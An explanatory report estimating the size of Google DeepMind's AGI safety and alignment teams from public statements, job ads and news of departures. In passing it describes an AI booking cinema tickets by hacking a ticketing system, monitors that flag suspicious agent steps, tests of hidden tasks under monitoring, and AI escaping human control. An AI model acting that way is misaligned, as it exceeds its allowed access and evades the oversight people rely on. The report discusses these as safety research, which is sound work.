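# How many people work on AGI safety, alignment and frontier safety at Google DeepMind

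## The safety teams at Google DeepMind and the ways to count them

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory and develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other AI products. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of the laboratory in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the job covers Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

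Google publishes no regular count of the Google DeepMind employees who work on keeping its AI systems from doing harm, and any number depends heavily on who is included. The count could cover one research team of a few dozen people, or a much larger set of engineers, policy writers, reviewers and security staff across the company.

Outsiders want to know how many people work on safety at Google DeepMind because headcount is one of the few signs of a company's safety effort that they could compare across companies and over time. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, surveys companies on their safety practices, frameworks and teams, and criticizes Elon Musk's company xAI for showing no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But none of the 37 indicators behind the grades is a staff total, and Google DeepMind got a D for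 existential safety, meaning its preparation for risks to humanity's survival, even though its safety team is ten years old. Headcount also does not show whether the research is good or whether product teams use it. Rohin Shah, who leads the laboratory's main team on existential risk, told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in December 2025 that getting safety work implemented inside a company is a bigger challenge than working out what to do.

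### What the work consists of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. AGI safety is the effort to prevent such systems from causing severe harm, including human extinction. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) name four areas of risk: misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm; misalignment, where the system pursues a goal people did not intend; accidents; and structural risks, which arise from the way many people and systems interact. An engineer in AGI safety might spend a day working on a monitor, a second AI system that watches a working AI agent and flags suspicious steps for review. The engineer would go through the cases the monitor missed, then look for a cheaper way to run it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026)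 report that their team and Google's security staff have already built such monitors into agents that Google uses internally.

Alignment is the part of AGI safety that deals with misalignment. In an example from Dragan and colleagues, an AI system asked to book cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. To train a model out of such behavior, someone has to notice it, which becomes harder as the model's abilities pass those of the people checking it. An alignment researcher might therefore run an experiment in which human raters check facts in an AI system's answers with varying amounts of AI help. Shah and Farquhar write that in one such study, evidence gathered by an AI system helped the raters a lot, but also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

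Frontier safety covers Google's most capable current and upcoming models. Staff in this area look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for ways to limit them. Google's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, links levels of dangerous capability to tests and protective measures. A risk assessor might write a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task while being monitored, and decide what score should concern the company.

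Responsibility, the loosest of these labels, covers harmful content, bias, the effects of chatbots on their users, and reviews before a launch. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)*, a job advertisement from mid-2025, describes testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The engineer might write test questions with a chemist, run them on an unreleased model, and explain the results to the managers who decide whether to release it. Others in the Responsibility unit study the psychological effects of talking to chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

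These kinds of work overlap. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons is frontier safety work, but the person who runs the test may work in Responsibility. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, the vice president of responsibility, explains that Google would not launch a model at a critical capability level without appropriate protections. Counting by kind of work would count some people twice, so counting by team is safer.

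### From one safety team to several

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By May 2022, its technical AGI safety group included an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team, both hiring. Roughly, the Alignment Team came up with approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team made those approaches work on the strongest models available.

The Alignment Team studied failures in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects at once, some purely conceptual. To start one, a member had to persuade a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and then find enough collaborators. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects and worked mostly with large language models. It planned to have AI systems criticize themselves, for instance through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human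 judges between them. Because such a method depends on the human judge, the team also recruited cognitive scientists to run experiments on people, and did not require them to have machine learning experience.

Both teams already had unclear boundaries. DeepMind told applicants that the lines between its research scientists, research engineers and software engineers were blurry, and that engineers could propose and lead projects. More than 100 people attended a two-hour workshop on alignment for DeepMind's researchers, which suggests interest in the subject but doesn't show how many people worked on it.

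The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), the main group at Google DeepMind for technical work on existential risk, grew out of these two teams. In August 2024 it had two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid current priorities for Gemini, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now has an area called deep alignment, whose members look for improvements likely to carry over to later systems and work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. This makes it harder than it was in 2022 to separate ASAT from the people who train Gemini.

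### Four boundaries

Below, a "boundary" is the rule for who is counted. As Google DeepMind was organized in 2024, each of the four boundaries in the table fits inside the next.

| Boundary | Who is inside | Who is still outside |
|---|---|---|
| ASAT | The researchers, engineers and managers of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team | People who train current Gemini models to behave safely |
| The AI Safety and Alignment organization | ASAT, Gemini Safety, and Voices of All in Alignment | Responsibility staff and other safety researchers in the laboratory |
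| All safety and responsibility staff in Google DeepMind | The organization above, the Responsibility unit, and other staff of the laboratory who work on safety | Security and trust-and-safety staff elsewhere in Google |
| Everyone at Google who contributes to safety | All of these, with security, trust-and-safety and product staff | Outside researchers and partner organizations |

Anca Dragan led the AI Safety and Alignment organization in 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026), the organization's Gemini Safety team is responsible for the safety and fairness of the latest Gemini models and does much of this work by training the models further and testing the results. Voices of All in Alignment works on models that can serve people with differing values and viewpoints.

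Counting only ASAT, rather than the whole organization, leaves out some of Google DeepMind's frontier safety staff. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* places the people who measure dangerous capabilities inside ASAT, but the Frontier Safety Mitigation team belongs to Gemini Safety, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026). That team builds classifiers to detect misuse and systems that issue strikes against the accounts of persistent offenders.

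Outsiders do not always distinguish between the two. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, lists risk assessment and mitigations together, along with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the Causal Incentives Working Group, which has members outside Google. Adding up the staff behind that list would give a total that matches none of the four boundaries.

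Google has also moved people into and out of Google DeepMind. In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in its Research division would join Google DeepMind, and that it had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team. As a result, some people with related jobs were inside the laboratory and others were outside it. In August 2026, news broke that Google DeepMind's Responsibility unit, which had about 90 people, was being transferred to Google's global affairs division. A transfer like that lowers a count of the laboratory by about 90 but doesn't change a count of all Google.

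The Google-wide boundary is the hardest to apply. Shah and Farquhar describe Frontier Safety as "spread across a huge number of teams across Google" and give no number. Google's report on its responsibility work (Google, 2026) covers policies on child safety, sexual content and medical information along with the Frontier Safety Framework. An employee who drafts rules on medical answers contributes to safety in the everyday sense but does hardly anything to prevent catastrophes from AGI. A Google-wide total would therefore be large and would not measure what most people who ask about AGI safety want to know.

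### Heads and hours

Even with a boundary fixed, staff can be counted by headcount or by full-time equivalent. Headcount is the number of people employed, whatever share of their time goes to the work. Full-time equivalent measures working time, so two people at half time count as one. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to statistics on research and development, defines both for research personnel. It separates internal staff, whom an organization employs, from external contributors, and includes technicians and other supporting staff who contribute directly to a project. Google's public remarks about its safety teams follow no such standard, so several groups of people could be included or left out.

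The total also depends on how managers are counted. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and King were co-chairs in 2025 of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Ibrahim could count as one member of the safety and responsibility staff by headcount, but perhaps only a small fraction of one by working time. In 2024, Dragan was on ASAT's leadership team and also led the organization that included ASAT.

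Searching a staff directory for "research scientist" would miss part of ASAT. The team has had its own small engineering group, which maintains tools for the researchers. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say they think of the jobs they offer as "member of technical staff", with some people closer to engineering and others to science. Interns are on the payroll for a few months, so whether they are included depends on the date of the count. Contractors, such as people hired to rate a model's answers, may work on safety full-time but be employed by another firm.

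Including outside researchers changes the count more than any other choice. In the year to early 2025, about ten members of ASAT supervised about 50 people from outside Google, who produced about 25 papers. Shah had put the team at between 30 and 50 people in August 2024, so including those 50 would at least have doubled it. The team has continued to advise outside researchers, on more than 70 pieces of work in the two years to July 2026.

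A hypothetical example shows how much the totals can differ. Suppose that 60 people do some safety work for a laboratory in a year. Thirty are researchers and engineers who work only on safety. Four are managers who spend half their time on it, and 16 are product engineers who spend a quarter of theirs. Four are interns who each stay for three months over the summer. The other six are university researchers whom the staff supervise but the laboratory does not pay.

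A press officer who counts every contributor reports 60. The personnel department counts employees on December 31, when the interns have left, and reports 50. An economist who wants the working time of paid staff over the whole year counts 30 for the full-time people, 2 for the managers, 4 for the product engineers and 1 for the interns:

30 + (4 × ½) + (16 × ¼) + (4 × ¼) = 37

All three have counted correctly, but they would also disagree about growth. If another 16 product engineers began giving a quarter of their time to safety the next year, and nothing else changed, the personnel department would report that the safety staff had grown by 32%, and the economist 11%.

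## What the team's leaders have said about its size

In August 2024, ASAT's leaders published a summary of about a year and a half of work. They said the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but didn't give the number of people. In the comments, a reader asked how large the AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety teams were. Shah answered that it depended "fairly significantly" on how one drew the boundaries, and that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible". This appears to be the only total that any of the team's leaders has made public.

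### Who is inside the range

AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety were the two parts of ASAT, so the range covers only ASAT. Shah added that it left out some people who worked on safety, such as those working on present-day safety or adversarial robustness. Present-day safety deals with questions such as whether a chatbot will help someone write a suicide note. Adversarial robustness means making a model withstand inputs designed to make it fail, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. These were only examples, so the range may leave out other groups too.

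The upper end of the range is two-thirds higher than the lower end. Shah presumably knew the people concerned and was unsure only about which of them to count as members. For the growth percentages, Shah had used "one specific but arbitrary" boundary, so someone on the team must have had exact counts for it, but the team didn't publish them. Reporting the midpoint of 40 as ASAT's size would be a mistake, because it may not match any boundary the team used.

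Shah didn't say who accounted for the difference between the low and high figures, which was as many as 20 people. Some may have done work close to Gemini Safety's. When another reader asked whether DeepMind did practical work on defending its models against attacks, the team replied that other teams did most of it, that Gemini Safety did a lot of automated red teaming (using software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave), and that ASAT had also contributed. The team said it had no "sharp and fast lines" between Gemini Safety and its own work. Most Gemini Safety projects, and several in ASAT, were meant to produce safety practices that could be tested right away.

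The team limited its work on the safety of current products, arguing that most of that work has little to do with misalignment and that doing only that would slow its research roughly tenfold. The boundary around ASAT therefore partly reflected a judgment about which problems would matter later, and someone who disagreed with that judgment could reasonably have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

The difference may also come from counting everyone who reported to one of ASAT's leaders, which would give a larger number than counting only the technical researchers and engineers. ASAT's leadership team consisted of Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Legg as executive sponsor. Dafoe also had a team working on AI governance, which Shah did not include when he later estimated what Google spent on technical AGI safety.

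### The February 2025 call for applicants

Half a year later, Shah invited engineers and researchers to apply to ASAT, which he described as small relative to Google but responsible for setting a company-wide approach to AGI safety. That description hardly limits how large the team could be, since a team of several hundred would also be small relative to Google.

Shah said that people were "by far" the team's biggest bottleneck and that none of its projects was short of computing power. Shah guessed that, for increases of up to 25%, adding a given percentage of people would do about ten times as much good as adding the same percentage of computing power. For a team of 30 to 50, a 25% increase means roughly 8 to 12 more people. Beyond that, Shah said, an extra person could even do harm if the team grew too fast.

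The roughly ten members who supervised about 50 outside researchers in the year to early 2025 would have made up between a fifth and a third of a team of 30 to 50. Shah said the team preferred projects that Google would eventually want to put into practice, or that needed something only a large laboratory has, such as the weights of the best models. When a member wanted to do other important work, he was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration. Some research that began with ASAT's staff was therefore done by people who would not appear in any staff count.

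Shah cited spending as evidence that Google DeepMind took AGI safety seriously. After a quick look through a list of grants, Shah was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on its team. Shah excluded Open Philanthropy's grants of $55 million for a policy research center and $30 million for OpenAI because neither seemed to be for technical AGI safety research.

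For Google, Shah counted only the operating costs of the people "motivated by AGI safety in particular". The count excluded other teams doing clearly relevant research, such as work on robustness or better ways to train models from human feedback. It also excluded governance staff, support for outside testers, and contributions to programs such as the AI Safety Fund.

Whether Shah's estimate includes someone depends on why they do the work. If two engineers ran the same robustness experiment, it would include only the one whose team exists because of AGI. That is reasonable for judging whether Google supports a group devoted to AGI safety, but it undercounts the people whose work would help. The comparison also can't be converted into a headcount, because Shah gave no amount for Google and such a team's costs include computing as well as salaries.

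### Figures for the interpretability team

In early 2025 ASAT advertised jobs in applied interpretability, a new group within the team that would use the internal signals of models to make Google's products safer. It told candidates that the group would at first consist of two people, the new hire and Arthur Conmy, the researcher who was setting it up.

The new hire would formally report to Neel Nanda, who leads ASAT's interpretability team, but Conmy would run the group day to day. Adding up the sizes of ASAT's subteams could therefore count these people twice, once under Conmy and again under Nanda.

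The figure for Nanda's team comes from an interviewer, Wiblin, who recorded the first part of their conversation on July 17 and 21, 2025. In the second part, which 80,000 Hours published on September 15, Wiblin said Nanda was leading a team of "I think eight people". He was asking what makes a good researcher, and Nanda answered without confirming or correcting the number. Nanda might well have let an error of one or two people pass, but would probably have objected if the team had been three times as large.

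Nanda also supervises people who don't work for Google, through MATS, a program that trains newcomers to AI safety research. Nanda takes on eight more about every six months and supervises them in pairs, for an hour and a half a week per pair. Because earlier groups tend to stay on, there were about 16 at the time of the interview, twice as many as on the staff team if Wiblin's figure was right. Wiblin may have confused the two groups of eight, but Wiblin described the team as "now at Google DeepMind" and mentioned the outside researchers separately in the same sentence.

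Eight people would be between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the 30 to 50 Shah had in mind a year earlier, which is plausible for one of ASAT's main research areas. This isn't enough to work out the total for 2025, because no leader has given comparable figures for the other areas. Nanda mentioned ASAT's small engineering group, which Vikrant Varma runs, but didn't say how many engineers it had.

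### Comparisons with Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2025, Shah wrote that Anthropic "likely has a substantially larger safety team" than Google DeepMind. He thought OpenAI's team had varied drastically in size, but had probably been similar in size to Google DeepMind's before people started to leave it.

Shah made these guesses while answering a worry that Google's bureaucracy stifled research. Shah estimated that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had produced fewer. Shah argued that if Anthropic's team was larger, Google DeepMind had produced more papers per person, for example twice as many if Anthropic's team was twice the size.

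Shah called this a "very dumb baseline" and said it left out the quality of the papers and all the work that companies keep private. ASAT's members had also supervised about 25 papers by outside researchers in a single year, and Shah didn't say whether the comparison included them. If it did, dividing the papers by ASAT's staff alone would overstate how much each employee produced. The calculation also assumes the sizes of the teams, so it isn't further evidence for them.

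Nanda's comparison covers only interpretability, but Nanda had some direct experience of Anthropic's team, having been about the fourth person to join it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the team now had "like 25+ people or something", which would make it at least three times as large as Wiblin's figure of eight. That fits Shah's guess about Anthropic, but it would be wrong to apply the same ratio to the two companies' overall safety efforts, because a company can put an unusually large share of its safety staff into one kind of research. Nanda was also describing a former employer from outside by then.

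In December 2025, Wiblin said that Anthropic seemed to be "hiring hand over fist" and that OpenAI always had a lot of openings, and asked whether Google DeepMind was in a similar position. Shah said it wasn't, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript: "we are hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI at the moment". If Anthropic's team was already larger, slower hiring at Google DeepMind would normally widen the gap, though that also depends on how many people left each company. The remark is even weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's team was larger than Google DeepMind's, because Shah knew people had been leaving OpenAI.

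In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah returned to the comparison, this time describing how ASAT's approach differs from what they perceive at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said, for instance, that the team tries to anticipate the technical tools that regulation would need, and prefers producing evidence to campaigning. It also works more on future systems, which they admit has probably made it late to some useful work on present ones. They didn't say whether the team was still smaller than Anthropic's.

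### What the newer statements reveal

Shah gave no staff number in the interview that Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025, and Wiblin didn't ask for one. But Shah described a good deal of relevant work outside ASAT. Google DeepMind's security team was then hiring engineers to work on AI control, the limiting and monitoring of AI systems so that they can't do serious damage even if they are misaligned. These engineers would work closely with ASAT but not belong to it. Shah expected control to become the main argument for why Gemini wouldn't cause harm by escaping human control in the next few years. A separate team tested how persuasive Gemini is, and Shah was not very familiar with the details.

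ASAT itself was looking for one engineer at the time, to run tests of dangerous capabilities and write Google's reports on them. Shah said that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who would implement obvious improvements, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This makes published research a poorer guide to the team's size, because an engineer who spends a year getting a safety measure into Gemini may not appear on any paper.

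Shah and Farquhar gave no staff number in July 2026 either. They described the team's work on monitoring and control, deep alignment, interpretability, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, tests of alignment, frontier safety, and a more theoretical project on what experiments can show about an AI system's goals. In the accompanying hiring post, they called deep alignment and stress testing (trying to break one's own safety measures) relatively new areas, and said they expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into putting research into practice.

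A team can cover more areas by hiring, but also by moving the people it has. The interpretability researchers, for example, had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal signals into recognizable concepts. After mostly disappointing results, they moved most of their effort to other topics. Some of them worked on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, and helped build the protections against misuse that Google now runs on Gemini. AI tools may also let the same number of people do more. Farquhar and Shah care mostly about how productive an applicant is with strong coding agents, allow the agents in all engineering interviews, and expect most people who refuse to use them to fail.

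A remark about hiring is the clearest sign of a heavier workload. The two authors write that the team still tries to hire excellent people first and then adapt its plans to suit them, as it always has, but with less freedom because it has taken on more ongoing responsibilities. Once a safety measure is part of a product, someone has to keep it working, so the team can't simply reassign everyone when a better idea comes along. That would be a reason to add staff, but neither author says how many people do this work.

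Advising on outside work doesn't settle the matter either. The team advised on 70 or more pieces of work in the two years to July 2026, or about 35 a year, compared with about 25 papers in the year to early 2025. The figures may not be comparable, since a "piece of work" need not be a paper. Even if supervision increased, a few enthusiastic mentors could account for the increase.

The 2024 range can't be assumed to still apply, because frontier safety work has since grown well beyond ASAT. A newer total for "AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety" could be several times higher even if ASAT had hired no one. A reader asked about the team's size in 2024, but no one who commented on the 2026 hiring post asked for an update. Commenters asked whether new graduates could apply, how to check a monitor once a model's reasoning is no longer readable, and where the team draws the line between research and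 advocacy.

### How much weight the figure can bear

Shah is closely involved in the team's work and is unlikely to be wrong about whether it has 30 people or 100. Team members have to convince Shah before they start a project, and Shah guessed in 2025 that Shah's own views drove about half of the team's priorities.

Shah's reply was still informal, a few sentences long, to a stranger's question, and it introduced the range with "I think". Shah didn't give the date of the count or say whether it included interns or how it treated managers who also had other jobs. These omissions make it hard to compare the range with a later figure, since a change from 35 to 45 could come entirely from a different choice of whom to count, but they matter little to a reader who only wants to know whether the team had tens or hundreds of members.

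The statements to applicants need more caution because they were meant to recruit. Describing a team as small makes each new member seem to matter more, and Shah told applicants in 2025 that they should expect to make a significant difference. But a recruiter also benefits from showing that the company supports the team generously, which is a reason to make it sound larger. Shah's guess that Anthropic had a substantially larger team supported the case that Google DeepMind got more done per person. The range of 30 to 50 is less suspect because it answered a direct question and was too wide to be useful as advertising.

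Shah has also argued against judging safety by what a company puts into it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah imagined a company announcing that it had spent 1,000 hours deciding what to do with a model, when contractors had done much of the work and nobody had used the results. Shah said that rewarding companies for such numbers would teach them to look good. The comment was about the detail in safety reports, but the same objection applies to headcount, which a company could raise by moving people into a safety team on paper. Wiblin had already argued that outsiders can judge how a company will behave later only by what it does now, and that they may prefer something they can easily see and grade.

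Google's general caution may partly explain why the team's size came out only in a reply to a reader. Shah described the company as "paranoid" about saying it is doing something, because it first wants to be sure that it can keep doing it. A published headcount would invite questions whenever it fell. To give outsiders more information, Shah would prefer that independent auditors examine what companies do in detail and publish their findings, with redactions if necessary. An auditor with access to the staff list could quickly replace the range with an exact number for each definition of the team.

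## Reported growth rates, hiring and departures

ASAT reportedly grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in 2024 up to August 20. Combined with Shah's range of 30 to 50 people, these rates give a rough idea of the team's earlier size. The team's leaders gave no rate for 2022, when both teams that later became ASAT were hiring.

Shah's boundary for who counted as part of the team was arbitrary, but he expected other boundaries to give similar growth percentages. That would be true if the number of borderline members grew about as fast as the core of the team, but not if most newcomers were borderline. For example, if a team with 20 core members and 10 borderline ones gained 10 more borderline members, it would grow by a third if borderline members were counted and not at all if they were excluded.

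That October, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reposted the summary in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They left the growth sentence unchanged, including "so far this year", so the percentages aren't a second measurement. Someone who saw only the October version would spread the 37% over nine or ten months instead of less than eight, and would underestimate the team's growth rate.

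### Working backward from August 2024

Growth of 39% multiplies a team by 1.39, and growth of 37% multiplies the result by 1.37:

1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The team therefore nearly doubled in less than 20 months. Dividing the August 2024 range by 1.37 gives the size at the end of 2023, and dividing that by 1.39 gives the size at the end of 2022:

30 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 22, and 22 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 16

50 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 36, and 36 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 26

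By this calculation, ASAT, or the teams it came from, had about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022 and 22 to 36 a year later. It grew by roughly 14 to 24 people between the end of 2022 and August 2024, with 8 to 14 of that net gain in 2024. The low ends of these ranges go together, as do the high ends, so a team of 26 at the end of 2022 would have grown to about 50 by August 2024.

Assuming whole numbers of people and ordinary rounding, no team that ended with 30 to 50 members could have grown by 39% and then by 37%. The closest fit is a team that grew from 23 to 32 and then to 44, but its second increase is exactly 37.5%, which Shah would have had to round down. The smallest team that fits both rates ends at 59 people, more than Shah thought defensible. Shah may also have counted part-time members as fractions, in which case this method can't narrow the range, so 44 is not a reliable estimate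 of the team's size.

ASAT was small, so its 37% growth meant only about 8 to 14 more people. With so few people, the growth rate is also sensitive to the date of the count. If a team of 22 gained eight people by August 20, it grew by 36%, but if two of them had started in September, the figure would have been 27%.

For the same reason, the 2024 rate is a poor guide to a full year. August 20 was the 233rd day of a year with 366, so the annual equivalent is:

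1.37^(366/233) ≈ 1.64

Growth for the year was about 64% if people kept arriving at the same pace until December, or 37% if nobody joined or left after August 20.

### Hiring, transfers and redrawn boundaries

Both percentages are net figures, so they don't measure how many people Google hired for the team. Departures lower them, and transfers from elsewhere in the company raise them as much as new hires do. For example, a team of 22 would grow by 36% if it recruited two people from outside Google, absorbed a group of four from another part of the lab, and reclassified two colleagues as members, but only two of those eight people would be new to the company.

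Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, which created plenty of opportunity for this. ASAT also took over from two earlier teams, and the 2023 growth rate would be too high if its starting figure covered only one of them. Shah deliberately chose one boundary for the percentages, so he probably applied it at each date. That would guard against reclassification but wouldn't exclude transfers.

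Whether a transfer adds to the amount of safety work depends on what the person did before. An engineer who used to speed up Gemini adds to Google's total by moving into ASAT, but a robustness researcher who moves and continues the same experiments does not. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, cited the company's continued support for the team's growth since 2016 as evidence that it takes AGI safety seriously. Where the people came from hardly matters to that argument, because Google was giving ASAT more of its staff either way.

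### What the same rates would give for July 2026

Projecting the August 2024 range forward by 23 months (about 1.9 years) gives very different results depending on the growth rate. The 38% rate in the table is the average of the two reported percentages, and the 20% rate is a slower one for comparison.

| Assumed growth per year | Multiplier over 1.9 years | Team in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 30 to 50 |
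| 20% | 1.41 | 42 to 71 |
| 38% | 1.84 | 55 to 92 |

These projections are not estimates of the team's size, because the 2024 figures don't show which growth rate applied afterward. Even the 38% rate depends on treating the 37% as a full year's growth. Using the annual equivalent of 64% instead would give a projection of 77 to 128. The calculation also uses the 2024 definition of the team, although frontier safety work has since spread across many teams at Google.

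To grow by 38% a year, ASAT would have needed a net gain of 25 to 42 people over the 23 months, or between one and two a month. At 20% a year, it would have needed 12 to 21. Counts of the people who joined and left would show which rate is closer to the truth, but the public record has only calls for applicants and a few resignations.

### The hiring rounds

The 2022 openings at the Alignment Team and the Scalable Alignment Team came before the period the percentages cover. Some people hired through them may still have contributed to the 39%, since a candidate who applied in May could easily have started the following January.

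In February 2025, Shah invited applications until at least the end of the month. ASAT planned to hire mostly engineers at first, then a more even mix of engineers and scientists from the same applications later in the year. Shah thought there would probably be no other public round in 2025, and encouraged people to apply even if they wanted to start much later. Because one announcement could lead to hires throughout the year, the number of announcements is a bad measure of growth.

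Shah warned against growing by more than about 25% in a short time, which is a little surprising because the team he led had recently grown by 37% in under eight months. The team may have found that pace hard to absorb. If many of the newcomers were transfers who already knew Google's systems, they would have needed less help than outside recruits. Either way, the warning is a reason to doubt that the leaders planned to keep growing at the 2024 pace.

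Shah's December 2025 remark to Wiblin about hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI fits any of the projections, since a team can grow by 20% or more a year and still hire less than a fast-growing competitor.

The team advertised several roles in the United States and Britain in July 2026 but did not say how many. The team says that after screening, a fairly small number of candidates go through about four interviews, and a very small number of those then meet the groups they might join. The process usually takes at least a couple of months, so hardly anyone hired in that round could have been on the staff in July. Some of the openings may have been for replacements, because at least one of the team's researchers left that same month.

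### Departures from the safety teams

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer, left in July 2026, according to his LinkedIn profile, but the news came out only in September. In a post on X that Reuters quoted, he said he had resigned from Google DeepMind, "where I worked on AGI safety and alignment research". He added that AI had the potential to kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out, according to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

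Josh Engels's departure made the news in the same week. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that Engels had recently left the AGI safety team and warned of immense harm from AI within five years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, covered the two resignations together and linked both to worries about the pace of AI development, though Chughtai had left about two months earlier.

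Engels was a research scientist on ASAT, where he studied how later stages of training change a model and tested the team's alignment measures for weaknesses. This description comes from *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile on the MATS training program's website that still lists him as a member of the team. Anyone counting staff from such profiles would have to check for people who had left.

Alex Turner gave the fullest account of a departure. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, after Turner had spent months trying to prevent it or attach binding limits. He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he could no longer work there in good conscience. But he had wondered in February whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, and he thought he would have stayed only a few more months without the contract, so it may mainly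 explain the timing of his departure.

OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, calls Turner an AI safety researcher, a description that doesn't identify his team. In 2024, Shah and colleagues named him among the researchers on their team who mentored outsiders, so Shah's range of 30 to 50 very likely included him.

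Geoffrey Irving left earlier, moving from DeepMind to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls seeing the move as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He has since decided to focus on alignment next. Departures like his shrink Google's team but may not reduce the number of people working on alignment for long.

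Most of the other departures reported in 2026 provide little information about the safety teams. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left Google for competing laboratories, and multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the Pentagon contract. When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Mayrhofer was outside ASAT, though a count of everyone at Google who contributes to safety might have included him.

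Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) likewise covers the whole laboratory. A former engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". ASAT has also shifted some effort from research papers to putting safety measures into Gemini. Some researchers could leave for the same reason, but others might stay because they are glad to see their work used, so ASAT's rate of departures could be higher or lower than the laboratory's.

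### Openings, exits and net size

The three known departures from ASAT in 2026 would be 10% of a team of 30, or about 3% of a team of 92. The true number could be much higher, because people who move quietly to another company or another part of Google may never make the news and are harder for an outsider to count than those who leave with a public warning. Turner remarked that employees who leave a leading AI laboratory often go straight to a competitor.

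A team can lose people and still grow. For instance, if a team of 40 loses six people in a year and hires 14, it ends the year 20% larger. An outsider who knew of only three of the resignations and one call for applicants couldn't tell whether the team was growing or shrinking. Even reliable totals for hires and resignations wouldn't show the net change without figures for transfers in and out.

Headcount also gives every departure the same weight. While planning his campaign, Turner judged that Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He was thinking about bargaining power and wanted a strategy that didn't require a large coalition, but a small safety team can also depend on a few people. If the only person who understands a monitor leaves and a new graduate arrives the same week, headcount stays the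 same, but work on that monitor may stop for months.

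## Reorganizations from 2023 to mid-2026 and what they did to the count

Google can change the number of safety staff at Google DeepMind by moving teams into or out of the laboratory, without hiring or losing anyone. It announced several such changes between April 2023 and April 2024. Frontier safety work then gradually spread from ASAT to many other teams at Google, which has done more than the announced changes to make a count of ASAT alone misleading.

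### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research into one unit, Google DeepMind. The merger added Brain's staff to the laboratory's headcount but did not increase Google's. A merger like this lowers the share of staff who work on safety, even if every safety researcher keeps the same job. For example, if a laboratory of 1,000 people with 25 safety researchers absorbs 1,000 people who don't work on safety, the share falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

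Brain did have some researchers whose work bore on safety. Nicholas Carlini joined it in 2018 and studied adversarial machine learning, which includes ways of tricking a model into failing. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) described leaving "Google DeepMind after seven years", although the merged laboratory was not yet two years old. Because of Carlini, a count of all the laboratory's safety researchers should have risen by one when Brain joined and fallen by one in March 2025, when Carlini left for Anthropic. Only the departure changed the size of Google's staff, because Brain was already part of Google. Neither change would have appeared in a count made by Shah's method, which excluded people working on adversarial robustness.

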